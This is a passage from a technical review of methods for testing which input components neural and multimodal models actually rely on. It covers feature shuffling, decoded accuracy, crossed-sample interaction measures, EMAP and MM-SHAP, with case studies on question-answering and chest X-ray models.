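Addepalli and colleagues propose that networks encode simple features many times and complex ones only a few times. They tested this on images of the digits 1 and 5, with the 1s on reddish backgrounds and the 5s on greenish backgrounds. The two colour ranges overlapped slightly, so colour was a less reliable clue than shape. Of the trained network's 32 final features, 26 closely tracked the colour and only 4 tracked the shape. The network's accuracy was 99.9% on ordinary images and 59.1% when the colours were random.

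Copies matter because standard training tends towards the maximum-margin rule when the final layer can separate the classes perfectly. Among all the weightings that classify every item correctly by at least a fixed margin, this rule has the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise of up to 0.5 in either direction. Addepalli and colleagues show that with one copy of each, the maximum-margin rule gives both a weight of 1. If the network makes d copies of x₁, every copy gets a weight of 2/(d + 1), and so does x₂. With nine copies, the total weight on x₁ is 1.8 and the weight on x₂ is 0.2.

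The rule favours x₁ because spreading weight across copies makes the sum of squares smaller. A single weight of 1.8 would add 3.24 to the sum, but nine weights of 0.2 add only 0.36.

If a tester shuffles x₂, accuracy stays at 100% because the label always follows x₁. When x₁ is positive, it is at least 0.5, so its copies add at least 0.9 to the score, while a conflicting x₂ can subtract at most 0.3. If the tester instead sets every copy of x₁ to its average value, zero, the label follows x₂ and accuracy is again 100%. The network has learned x₂ perfectly, and its final layer can use it, but x₂ never affects a decision while x₁ is present.

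This explanation fits the MNIST-CIFAR results, but the copies were counted on the coloured digits. In the MNIST-CIFAR network, each half of the image had 512 features, so any copying had to happen within each set of 512. Differences in feature size could also have favoured the digits.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) give some theoretical support for copying in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They prove that when a small network starts from very small weights, the hidden units that come to dominate cluster around a few directions. Those directions depend on the data, not on the number of units, so a wider network tends to gain more copies rather than more kinds of feature.

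### Retraining only the final layer

If a network's features already encode B, training a new final layer may be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this on several datasets with misleading clues in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which the clue no longer predicted the label.

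They also measured decoded accuracy on two-class images with a 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half contained another digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress), or a vehicle (car or truck). When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group, so they relied entirely on the top digit. Yet new final layers on the same networks could classify the bottom digits and the clothes with high accuracy.

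This seems to show that the networks had learned about the bottom half. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained control networks on the top digits alone, then trained new final layers to classify the bottom halves. The controls had never learned to recognise the bottom pictures, so any success had to come from features that transferred from the top digits. Their accuracy was:

- 92.5% on the bottom digits
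- 92.1% on the clothes
- 61.4% on the vehicles

For the bottom digits, the original network's decoded accuracy was about 99%, clearly higher than the control's. For clothes and vehicles, it was about the same as the control's. So when the top digit was a perfect clue, there was no evidence that the networks had learned anything specific about clothes or vehicles, even though decoded accuracy for clothes was high.

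When the top digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of training images, however, decoded accuracy beat the control on all three datasets and came close to that of networks trained on the bottom halves alone. A few exceptions in the training data were enough for the networks to learn the harder component, even if they still relied heavily on the easier one.

Pretraining raises a similar problem with photographs. Here is the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA:

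| Source of the features | Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | New | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | New | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | Original | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| The dataset only | New | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a new final layer reached 88.7% using features from a network that had never been trained on the dataset. Most of the 92.9% therefore provides little evidence of what the network learned from Waterbirds, which has only about 4,800 training images. CelebA is much larger, and a network trained on it from random weights had a decoded accuracy of 85.0%, so that network probably learned about hair colour from CelebA.

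Kirichenko and colleagues also found a real case of one component outweighing another. They trained a network on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The original final layer could already recognise the birds when there was no background associated with the other class. In a network trained with 95% matching backgrounds, the scores for a whole image were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

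### How decoded accuracy can mislead

Even without transfer or pretraining, a new final layer can pick up information too faint to affect the network's predictions. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a single network on both halves of ten-class MNIST-CIFAR images and measured decoded accuracy for the photographs throughout training. It peaked at about 45%, while the same kind of network trained on photographs alone reached around 90%.

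Later in training, the result depended on whether the new layer was fitted with a penalty on large weights. With a mild penalty, decoded accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the new layer needed weights about 50 times larger. The information was still present, but it had become very weak relative to the digit features.

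*Beyond Decodability* (2026) found the same thing in speech models. In a model trained to identify speakers, a classifier could recover speech sounds from the top layers, although those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the layers' activity.

In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, decodability depends on the features, the type of decoder and the error that the tester will accept. A small neural network may recover information that a single layer cannot, but it may also perform some computation that the original network never learned. A tester who wants to know what the final layer could have used should therefore choose a decoder of the same type as that layer.

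Decoded accuracy can also underestimate what a network has learned. Many image networks average each feature over the whole picture just before the final layer, and *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) showed that this can mix previously separate information. Chew and Wang trained networks on MNIST-CIFAR images in which the digit usually matched the label, then swapped each half of an image with the same half of another and measured how much the output changed. At single locations in the last feature maps, activity often depended almost entirely on one half of the image. After averaging, most features depended on both halves, so a new final layer could not discard the digits without also losing information about the photographs.

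Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each location, and trained it together with a new final layer. The table gives the photograph's share of the total effect on the output, and accuracy on images whose digit did not match the label:

| Network | Photograph's share of the effect | Accuracy on mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 67.5% |
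| New final layer | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| New attention module and final layer | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The attention module almost removed the digit's influence, but accuracy rose by only 3.4 points more than with a new final layer alone. Extra capacity does not explain the module's advantage, since retraining the last convolutional layer adjusted more weights but raised the photograph's share to only 85.7%. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same place, the module did about as well as a new final layer.

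### Used and encoded information in larger models

The distinction also applies to layers within a model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, decoders could read the count from the parts of the model's internal state that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding parts did change the answer, although decoders recovered little about the count from them. Decoding accuracy therefore does not establish whether a model uses a component.

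Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used twelve benchmarks to test three models that answer questions about images, in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They could decode the visual evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. Evidence that affects the output only in the final layers is still used, so this is partly a finding about where in the model the evidence takes effect.

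*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 samples on which one such model's answers barely responded to changes in the image. In six models, simple decoders applied to the part that processes images distinguished altered images from originals with 72–79% accuracy. The paper subtracts the share of answers that changed from this accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. That exaggerates the difference, because a decoder would score 50% by guessing with equal numbers of altered and original images. Detecting an alteration is also easier than encoding the detail that a question asks about.

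*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives some idea of how often encoded information goes unused. It checked models trained on electrical recordings of the brain for 63 known features of the signal, across 15 combinations of model and task, or 945 cases in total. The feature was both encoded and used in 68.6% of cases, encoded but not detectably used in 21.1%, and not encoded in 10.4%. So roughly a quarter of the encoded features had no detectable use. The researchers tested for use by erasing features from the model's internal state. Erasing a feature can also remove part of any related feature, so the true share of unused features may be higher.

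### What to conclude when shuffling makes no difference

If shuffling B leaves accuracy the same, within a margin chosen in advance, a tester can conclude that the network's accuracy does not depend on the information in B. If the predicted labels also stay the same, the tester can conclude that B was not used in the decision. Neither result supports the claim that the network has not learned B. That claim requires a decoded accuracy no better than the control's, and even then it covers only what that type of decoder can read.

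Decoded accuracy measured on one network may not hold for a network trained differently. On MNIST-CIFAR, Vasudeva and colleagues found higher decoded worst-group accuracy in networks trained with Adam than with SGD.

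## How to test models that combine the two components

Shuffling one component at a time works well when each component provides its own evidence about the label, but it is incomplete when the components interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

### Why the two drops do not add up

Suppose A and B are each +1 or −1 with equal odds, independently of each other, and the label is their product. This is the matching rule from earlier, since the product is +1 when A and B match. Shuffling either component lowers a perfect model's accuracy to 50%, yet neither component predicts the label by itself, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent example to show that shuffling an input can lower a model's accuracy even if that input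 alone has no relation to the label.

The two drops total 100 points, although the model was only 50 points above chance, because both drops contain the same 50 points. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the drop for one input includes the importance of all its interactions with other inputs. An interaction between A and B therefore counts in both drops.

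Training a separate model on each component does not solve the problem. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) notes that such models underestimate the contribution of inputs that complement each other. The product example is an extreme case of this.

The drops also do not measure shares of information. Information theory can split the information that two components provide about an outcome into four parts: what only A provides, what only B provides, what either provides (redundant information) and what only the two together provide (synergistic information). In both the product example and the three-rule example, A and B together provide one bit about the label, but that bit is entirely synergistic in the first and entirely redundant in the second. Two drops cannot determine four quantities. The drops also depend on the model, since sign(A)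 and sign(B) have opposite drops on identical data.

Fang and colleagues estimated these four parts for models that answer questions about music videos, using the model's own answer as the outcome. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, on questions meant to require both picture and sound, their figures imply that 59% of the information came only from the video, 27% only from the sound and 13% from the combination. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 62% to 58%. These results are compatible because a component can influence many answers without making many more of them correct. The information figures are less direct measurements than accuracy because they depend on a statistical estimator and on replacing the missing sound or video with noise.

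Additive models can also lose accuracy when either input is shuffled, so a drop in both shuffles doesn't prove there is an interaction. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model to data in which two inputs were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model contained 0.36 times the first input minus 0.36 times the second, and these terms nearly cancelled on the unshuffled data. Shuffling either input stopped them from cancelling, so the model's errors grew and both inputs seemed important. A drop with same-class donors is a better hint of an interaction. These donors lower accuracy to 50% in the product example, but they can also lower it when a model uses details that vary within a class.

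### Crossing two samples

The way to see an interaction is to change both components, separately and together. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, do this with a method they call the Factorized Modality Diagnostic. They published it in September 2026 for models that answer questions about an image and a sound track. It works as follows:

1. Choose a question about one component, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and two samples with different correct answers. Call the sample with the answer yes the own sample and the other one the partner.
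2. Combine each image with each sound. This gives four inputs: the two original samples and two conflict inputs.
3. Run the model on all four and record the answer margin, which is the logarithm of the probability of yes minus the logarithm of the probability of no. A positive margin means that the model prefers yes.
4. Calculate the effect of the sound, the effect of the image and their interaction.

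Let m₁ be the margin for the own sample, m₂ the margin after swapping in the partner's sound, m₃ the margin after swapping in the partner's image, and m₄ the margin after swapping both. Then

sound effect = ½ × [(m₁ − m₂) + (m₃ − m₄)]

image effect = ½ × [(m₁ − m₃) + (m₂ − m₄)]

interaction = ½ × [(m₁ − m₂) − (m₃ − m₄)]

Each main effect averages the change from swapping one component over both versions of the other. The interaction is half the difference between those two changes. Finally,

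Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|sound effect| + |image effect|)

The index is 0 if only the sound matters, 0.5 if the two components matter equally, and 1 if only the image matters. Ideally, it is 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the image.

Here is an example:

| Image | Sound | Margin | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 3 | Yes |
| Own | Partner's | 1 | Yes |
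| Partner's | Own | 1 | Yes |
| Partner's | Partner's | −3 | No |

A margin of 3 means that the model considers yes about 20 times as likely as no, and a margin of 1 means about 2.7 times. Swapping the sound lowers the margin by 2 with the sample's own image and by 4 with the partner's, so the sound effect is 3. The image effect is also 3, the interaction is ½ × (2 − 4) = −1, and the index is 3/6 = 0.5. The model therefore relies on the image as much as on the sound, even though the question is about sound. A tester who looked only at answers might conclude that the model needs neither component, because neither swap alone changes the preferred answer for the original sample.

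If the tester started from the partner sample instead, either swap would change the answer from no to yes. Shuffling a whole test set includes swaps in both directions, so it would detect some reliance here, but a test that altered only the samples with the answer yes would not.

The index also distinguishes sign(A) from sign(2A + B), which shuffled accuracy could not do. If A is the sound, B is the image and each rule's score is the margin, the score A has a sound effect of 2, an image effect of 0 and an index of 0. The score 2A + B has a sound effect of 4, an image effect of 2 and an index of one third.

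A ceiling on the margin can produce an interaction even if the model does not combine evidence in any interesting way. If the sound and the image both support "yes", the margin may be close to its ceiling, so removing one of them makes little difference. Ma and Lin compared seven combinations of model and prompt and found average interactions from −0.05 to −0.56. They would expect negative values like these from such a ceiling.

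### A combination that the crossed design misses

The diagnostic cannot detect the interaction in the product example if it uses only pairs with different labels. Two such samples always differ in exactly one component, because changing both A and B would leave their product the same. Suppose one sample has A = +1 and B = +1, and its partner has A = +1 and B = −1. Swapping A does nothing and swapping B reverses the answer, so the interaction is zero. It is also zero for pairs that differ in A, where only swapping A reverses the answer. Averaged over all these pairs, the two effects are equal and the index is 0.5, the same as for a model that adds equal evidence from each component.

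The interaction appears in pairs with the same label. If one sample has A = B = +1 and its partner has A = B = −1, the product is +1 for both original samples and −1 for both mixtures. With the product as the margin, both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 2. For pairs with the label −1, the interaction is −2. A tester who suspects this kind of rule should therefore also cross samples with the same label, and average the absolute value of the interaction.

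Ma and Lin designed the diagnostic for questions that one component should answer, where this problem matters less. Some questions need both components, such as whether the cello in the video is always playing. If the image comes from one clip and the sound from another, such a question has no known correct answer.

### What the crossed design found

Ma and Lin tested eight combinations of model and prompt on the questions about sound in MUSIC-AVQA, a collection of questions about music videos. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni, three further-trained versions of it, and MiniCPM-o-2.6, which comes from another developer. The average index for each combination was between 0.42 and 0.57, so swapping the image moved the answer about as much as swapping the sound did.

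On questions about the image, the index was between 0.72 and 0.80 for the three publicly released models. On AVQA, a collection about everyday sounds, it was between 0.29 and 0.39 for questions about sound. The method therefore does not produce 0.5 automatically, and how much the models rely on the image also depends on the material.

The researchers then had one of the further-trained models write out its answers. On conflict inputs, 43.1% of the answers followed the sound, and nearly all the rest followed the image. The model's accuracy on the original, matched inputs was 61.5%. A model that ignored the image would do equally well on both, so the conflicting images lowered this model's accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the sound instead, and treating the image's answer as correct, would have lowered it by only about 6 points. The model was not very good at these yes-or-no questions even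 on matched inputs, so it is unclear how a more capable model would handle the same conflicts.

Ma and Lin went on to train this model on crossed inputs. For each one, the correct answer came from the component that the question was about. The training data contained 6,176 inputs and shared no questions or clips with the tests. These are the results for questions about sound:

| Measure | Test questions | Before | After |
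|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Index | 128 held-out questions | 0.559 | 0.224 |
| Shortcut Index | 65 development questions | 0.549 | 0.187 |
| Written answers that follow the sound on conflict inputs | 65 development questions | 43.1% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy on matched inputs, from margins | 65 development questions | 64.2% | 72.3% |

The researchers used the development questions to make design choices and the held-out questions only for a final check, so the first row is the best evidence that training reduced the index. The bootstrap interval for the reduction in that row, computed by resampling whole questions, is 0.28 to 0.39.

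Accuracy on matched inputs is a much weaker indication of what changed. It rose by 8 points here, which a developer could easily have attributed to better audio recognition in general. When the training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the accuracy of written answers on matched inputs fell slightly, from 61.5% to 60.0%, while the share of answers that followed the sound on conflict inputs rose from 43.1% to 60.8%. The model had become about as accurate with a conflicting image as with a matching one.

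The index uses the absolute value of the image effect on each question, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel, and random variation alone keeps it above zero. An index of 0.187 therefore does not mean that the image still pushed answers in a consistent direction, since the average image effect on the development questions fell from 1.05 to nearly zero (0.07). A tester should report the signed effects alongside the index.

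The index can also improve much more than the answers do. In one control, Ma and Lin trained the model on swaps in a single direction for each pair. This achieved about 80% of the full method's reduction in the index. But only 45.1% of written answers on held-out conflict inputs followed the sound, compared with 61.3% for the full method and 42.8% before training. Part of the shortfall came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Without those answers, the figures were 55.1%, 67.0% and 43.0% respectively.

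The researchers built the training inputs the same way as the test inputs, so the model might have learned something specific to swapped clips. The improvement on matched inputs is evidence against this, as are the results on AVQA, which they did not use for training. On AVQA, the index fell from 0.392 to 0.218, and accuracy on matched inputs rose from 68.3% to 82.2%.

### Removing the interaction from a model

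The crossed design measures how much each component moves the answer. A different method measures how much of a model's accuracy depends on interactions. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call it empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. It replaces the model's scores with the closest scores that are additive, meaning that each is a number that depends only on A plus a number that depends only on B. The steps for N test items are:

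1. Run the model on every pairing of an A with a B, which takes N² runs, and record its score for each class.
2. For each item, average the scores that its A receives with every B, and the scores that its B receives with every A.
3. Add the two averages and subtract the average over all pairings.
4. Choose the class with the highest resulting score, and compare the accuracy of these choices with the original model's accuracy.

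One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the overall average, but the average should be subtracted, as it is in the algorithm and the worked example. Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the best additive fit, by squared error, to the model's scores over all N² pairings.

The procedure changes the earlier margins of 3, 1, 1 and −3 to additive margins of 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5. For the own sample, both averages are 2 and the overall average is 0.5, so the new margin is 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. Both main effects are still 3, but the interaction is now zero. No preferred answer changes, so this model loses no accuracy. In the product example, every average is zero, so the additive version can only guess.

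A model's scores can contain an interaction even when the loss is zero. For example, if a rule returns +1 only when both components are +1, changing A matters only when B is +1, but an additive score with a suitable threshold gives the same labels. Hessel and Lee point out that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, all except the matching rule and its opposite. But when each component consisted of three yes-or-no features, additive scores could not exactly reproduce any of more than 5 million random logical rules.

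Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on tasks where interactions should matter. In an artificial task, each item contained two lists of numbers, and the label depended on whether their dot product was positive. A neural network scored 99.0%, and its additive version scored 53.8%. On two benchmarks of questions about photographs, they tested LXMERT, the model that also appeared in the shuffling results of Gat and colleagues:

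| Benchmark | LXMERT | Additive version | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The additive version for VQAv2 still has access to every photograph, but it does no better than simple models of the time that were given only the questions, which scored about 44%. LXMERT therefore seems to gain little from a photograph except in combination with the question. This is expected, since the same photograph can come with many questions that have different answers. The 32.5-point drop after shuffling the photographs could not have shown this by itself, because it includes both what a photograph contributes alone and what it contributes in combination with the question.

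The results were very different on seven other tasks, which involved labelling Instagram, Twitter and Reddit posts, each with an image and a text, for attributes such as sentiment or the author's intent. On six of them, the best interactive model lost at most 0.2 points when EMAP removed its interactions. The model and its additive version also chose the same label for more than 95% of items, so their similar scores were not simply due to gains and losses cancelling out. On the seventh task, which was about how a tweet's text relates to its image, the loss was 2.4 points.

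These results undermine the common argument that a model that can represent interactions owes its advantage over a linear model to them. On one of the sentiment tasks, such a model scored 80.9% and a linear model scored 76.1%. But the additive version of the better model scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its advantage came from processing the text and the image better individually. The finding applies to models from 2020. The tasks may still contain useful interactions, and Hessel and Lee suggest that the models may have needed more data to learn them.

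EMAP's main technical weakness is that it depends even more than shuffling on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. With 500 items, only one pairing in 500 is real. Molnar and colleagues warn that unrealistic combinations are especially likely to mislead when a model relies on interactions, so some of the measured loss may come from erratic scores on mismatched pairs. Another additive classifier, fitted only to real pairings, might be more accurate than EMAP's.

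### When the extra runs are worth it

A tester should start by shuffling each component separately, which takes 20,000 altered runs for 10,000 items. If accuracy stays the same when B is shuffled, EMAP is usually unnecessary, because an interaction that improved accuracy would normally make accuracy drop in both tests.

The crossed design is worth using when one component ought to decide the answer and the other usually agrees with it. It takes only four runs per pair, and Ma and Lin needed only 3,092 inputs for all their MUSIC-AVQA tests. Finding the pairs is harder. Of the 2,521 questions they considered, only 387 had at least two samples with each answer. A question written for a single photograph cannot be crossed this way. If a model does not return answer probabilities, the tester can still count how often its answers on conflict inputs follow each component.

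EMAP is worth running when both shuffles lower accuracy and someone wants to claim that the model succeeds by combining its inputs. It would take 100 million model runs for 10,000 items. Hessel and Lee suggest repeating it on random samples of about 500 items, which takes 250,000 runs per sample, and they averaged the results from 15 such samples for the photograph benchmarks. A tester who only wants to know the size of the interactions in the scores can use the H-statistic, which Molnar and colleagues describe. It compares the joint effect of two inputs with the sum of their separate effects.

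EMAP cannot replace the shuffles, because a model that ignores the images is already additive and loses no accuracy under EMAP. Gat and colleagues also distinguish measuring the benefit of interactions from measuring reliance on each component.

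## What the test has found in models of images, text and sound

In 2021, Gat and colleagues ran the test on models that answer questions about photographs, videos and dialogues. These models are now old, but the results include a clear case of a model that scored higher without making better use of its images.

### A higher score with less use of the images

The case comes from VQA-CP, which splits the VQAv2 questions so that the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. A model that has only learned which answers are common should therefore do badly. CSS, then the most accurate model on VQA-CP, creates extra training items by masking important objects in the images or words in the questions and giving these items different answers. LMH is an older method that discourages a model from relying on patterns in the questions.

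| Questions | Model | Standard accuracy | Images shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | CSS | 57.89% | 36.46% | 21.4 |
| All | LMH | 52.23% | 27.14% | 25.1 |
| Yes/no | CSS | 83.11% | 82.52% | 0.6 |
| Yes/no | LMH | 73.75% | 60.49% | 13.3 |
| Number | CSS | 51.34% | 44.50% | 6.8 |
| Number | LMH | 37.40% | 30.35% | 7.1 |
| Other | CSS | 46.48% | 10.12% | 36.4 |
| Other | LMH | 46.10% | 10.17% | 35.9 |

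CSS was more accurate overall than LMH, but it lost a smaller share of its standard accuracy when the images were wrong. CSS lost 37.0%. Gat and colleagues report a loss of 45.4% for LMH, although the figures in the table give 48.0%. On yes/no questions, CSS did almost as well with a random photograph as with the right one. It did use the questions, because shuffling them lowered its yes/no accuracy to 43.84%.

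The two models scored nearly the same on the "other" questions, so almost all of CSS's advantage came from yes/no and number questions. With the images shuffled, CSS was still ahead by 22 points on yes/no questions and by 14 on number questions, so its advantage did not depend on the images.

Gat and colleagues traced the advantage to how often each answer appeared in training. For example, the correct answer to every test question beginning with "has" was yes, while in LMH's training data it was always no. With the extra items in CSS, the training answers were evenly split between yes and no. CSS answered yes to all of these test questions, while LMH answered yes to 47%.

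To check this explanation, the researchers retrained LMH with the same balance of answers as CSS but left every image and question unaltered. Its accuracy rose to 57.54%, within 0.35 points of CSS, so the gain did not require altered images or questions. An even split of answers does not by itself explain why CSS answered yes every time.

### Inputs that seem to make no difference

On SocialIQ, the task of judging proposed answers to questions about videos, the benchmark's original model depended very little on the videos. Shuffling the videos lowered its accuracy from 64.84% to 63.79%, and shuffling the questions instead lowered it to 64.32%. Shuffling the proposed answers lowered it to 56.73%, about what a model would score by always giving the most common label. The answer-only model from the earlier example scored 68.65%, higher than the original model did even without shuffling.

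Gat and colleagues found the reason by looking at items where the right video made little difference. Correct answers tended to be positive in tone and incorrect ones negative. A standard sentiment detection tool scored 66.70% on SocialIQ without being trained on it. The benchmark is therefore largely at fault, because training on it rewards a model for detecting tone.

A drop of zero is harder to interpret in visual dialogue, where a model answers a series of questions about a captioned photograph. For each question, the model ranks 100 candidate answers. Its score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the correct answer comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. A model called LS scored 69.00% with both the right captions and random ones. Shuffling the photographs lowered its score to 52.06%.

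Gat and colleagues write that the models seem to ignore the caption, which suggests that its information is redundant. But even if the caption only repeats what the photograph shows, a model might use it when the photograph is no help, whereas a model that ignores the caption never would. A tester could separate these cases by giving each question a random photograph and a random caption from different donors. If LS then scored well below 52.06%, the captions must have been helping it when the photograph was wrong.

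Sound played a similar supporting role in counting the people in a scene from a picture and a recording. The score was 100% minus the average percentage error. With good pictures, shuffling the sound lowered the score from 77.71% to 73.88%. With poor pictures, the score fell from 72.51% to 66.58%, a drop of 5.9 points that the paper lists as 9.9. One of these figures must be a misprint, but either way sound mattered more when the pictures were poor. A small drop on clean data therefore does not show that a modality is useless when the other one deteriorates.

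Gat and colleagues conclude that newer, more accurate models consistently use images less. Their tables support this for VQA-CP but not in general. On VQAv2, LXMERT was the most accurate of the four models, and its accuracy also fell the most when the images were shuffled. In visual dialogue, LS scored higher than an earlier model, FGA, and lost more when the photographs were shuffled (16.9 points against 14.0).

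They also write that models mostly ignore the images on VQAv2's yes/no questions. LXMERT's accuracy on those questions fell from 85.30% to 64.58%. Always giving the most common answer would score 49.49%, so more than half of LXMERT's advantage over that baseline depended on having the right image.

### Inputs that a model uses but misreads

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) argue that accuracy is the wrong basis for measuring how much a model uses an input. Suppose a model miscounts the people in a photograph and answers 3 instead of 4. After the shuffle, it miscounts those in another photograph and answers 7. The model used both photographs, but both answers were wrong, so this item adds nothing to the drop in accuracy. An inaccurate model can have many such items.

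Their other example is the task of deciding whether an image and a sentence match. A model that correctly says a picture of a dog doesn't match a sentence about a cat will usually give the same answer when the picture is replaced with a random one. The answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't drop, even though the model compared the two inputs.

This objection is strongest for test sets that contain only mismatched pairs. If half the pairs match, shuffling turns nearly all of those into mismatches, and a perfect model's accuracy falls to about 50%.

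The alternative that Parcalabescu and Frank propose, also called MM-SHAP, measures changes in the model's output score instead of its accuracy. It divides the text into words or parts of words and the image into patches, hides random sets of these pieces, and records how the score changes. From the changes, it estimates a Shapley value for each piece, using the same rule that Hu and colleagues applied to whole components. Let Φ_T be the sum of the absolute values for the text and Φ_I the sum for the image. Then

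text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

and the image share is the remainder.

In tests of six models, CLIP used the two inputs about equally, LXMERT relied more on images, and four versions of ALBEF relied more on text. But Gat and colleagues found that shuffling the questions reduced LXMERT's accuracy on VQAv2 more (41.6 points) than shuffling the images did (32.5). The results can both be right, because the first tests measured changes in the score and Gat and colleagues measured changes in accuracy.

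MM-SHAP blacks out the hidden patches, so it has the same problems as other blank inputs. It also reports only each input's share of the contribution, so a model whose score barely responds to either input can have the same 50–50 split as a model that responds strongly to both.

A simpler answer to the objection is to keep the shuffle but also count changed answers. The miscounted photographs would then register, because the answer went from 3 to 7. However, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions. Instead of using donors, they cut each image into small squares and rearranged them:

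| Version | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, rearranged images | Drop | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.5% | 43.8% | 12.8 | 48.2% |
| Further training on text questions | 56.3% | 45.8% | 10.5 | 50.0% |
| Further training on image questions | 58.8% | 48.8% | 10.0 | 39.7% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 16.5 | 30.2% |

CORAL is their own version, which they trained to answer correctly and to change its answer when the original image was replaced with a similar one that had a different answer. It has the largest drop but the fewest changed answers.

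Their other figures show how this happened. In the original model, about 27% of all answers went from right to wrong, 14% from wrong to right, and 7% from one wrong answer to another. For CORAL, these shares were about 22.5%, 6% and 2%. Many of the original model's changes therefore offset each other and did not affect its accuracy, and some may have come from unstable answers rather than from useful information in the image. The difference between the two drops is also within the margin of error.

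Changed answers are easier to interpret when the correct answer is known to change. *VisualFLIP* (2026) is a benchmark of paired images for which the same question has different answers. Its Collapse Rate is how often a model gives the same answer for both images, among pairs where it gets at least one right. A repeated answer must be wrong for one of the images, so it can't be justified by saying that the difference between them was irrelevant to the question.

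### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Same-class donors offer another way to separate useful changes from instability. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. When a system answered one of these finding questions correctly, they swapped in another patient's X-ray, once with the same label for that finding and once with the opposite label. Five of the systems received both the image and the question:

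| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, so there is no good evidence that it responded to the findings. A tester who used only opposite-label donors might have concluded that it made some use of the findings.

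Accuracy after the swap would also have been misleading. Mistral-Small-4-119B's answers matched the labels of the new X-rays on 59.6% of the finding questions, almost the same as the weakest system that did use the images (59.9%). But it rarely answered yes, and always answering no would have scored 59.5%, because the finding was absent from that share of the new X-rays.

The first three systems in the table responded to the label but kept about half of their correct answers when it reversed. A simple classifier that received only the X-ray also kept about 40% of its correct answers under the same swap, so misreading the replacement X-ray probably explains much of this. The result therefore does not prove that the three systems took those answers from the question.

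The results also varied by finding. For pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, these three systems and the image-only classifier changed 67–92% of their correct answers. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed less than 6%.

Some of the trouble came from the questions, 452 of which asked about a finding that was always present. A model that received no images scored 91.8% on this group, higher than any of the three multimodal systems that used the X-rays. Always answering yes would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on yes items and no items, on questions whose answers did depend on the X-ray. The text-only model scored 53.0% and Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%.

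On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The X-rays evidently contained information that the systems failed to use, so better questions would not have removed the gap.

Swapping the X-rays was a better test than removing them would have been. When the researchers supplied random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, the three multimodal systems that used X-rays answered no to every finding question they answered. Their accuracy then depended only on how many of the correct answers were no. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

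### When the accompanying text contains the answer

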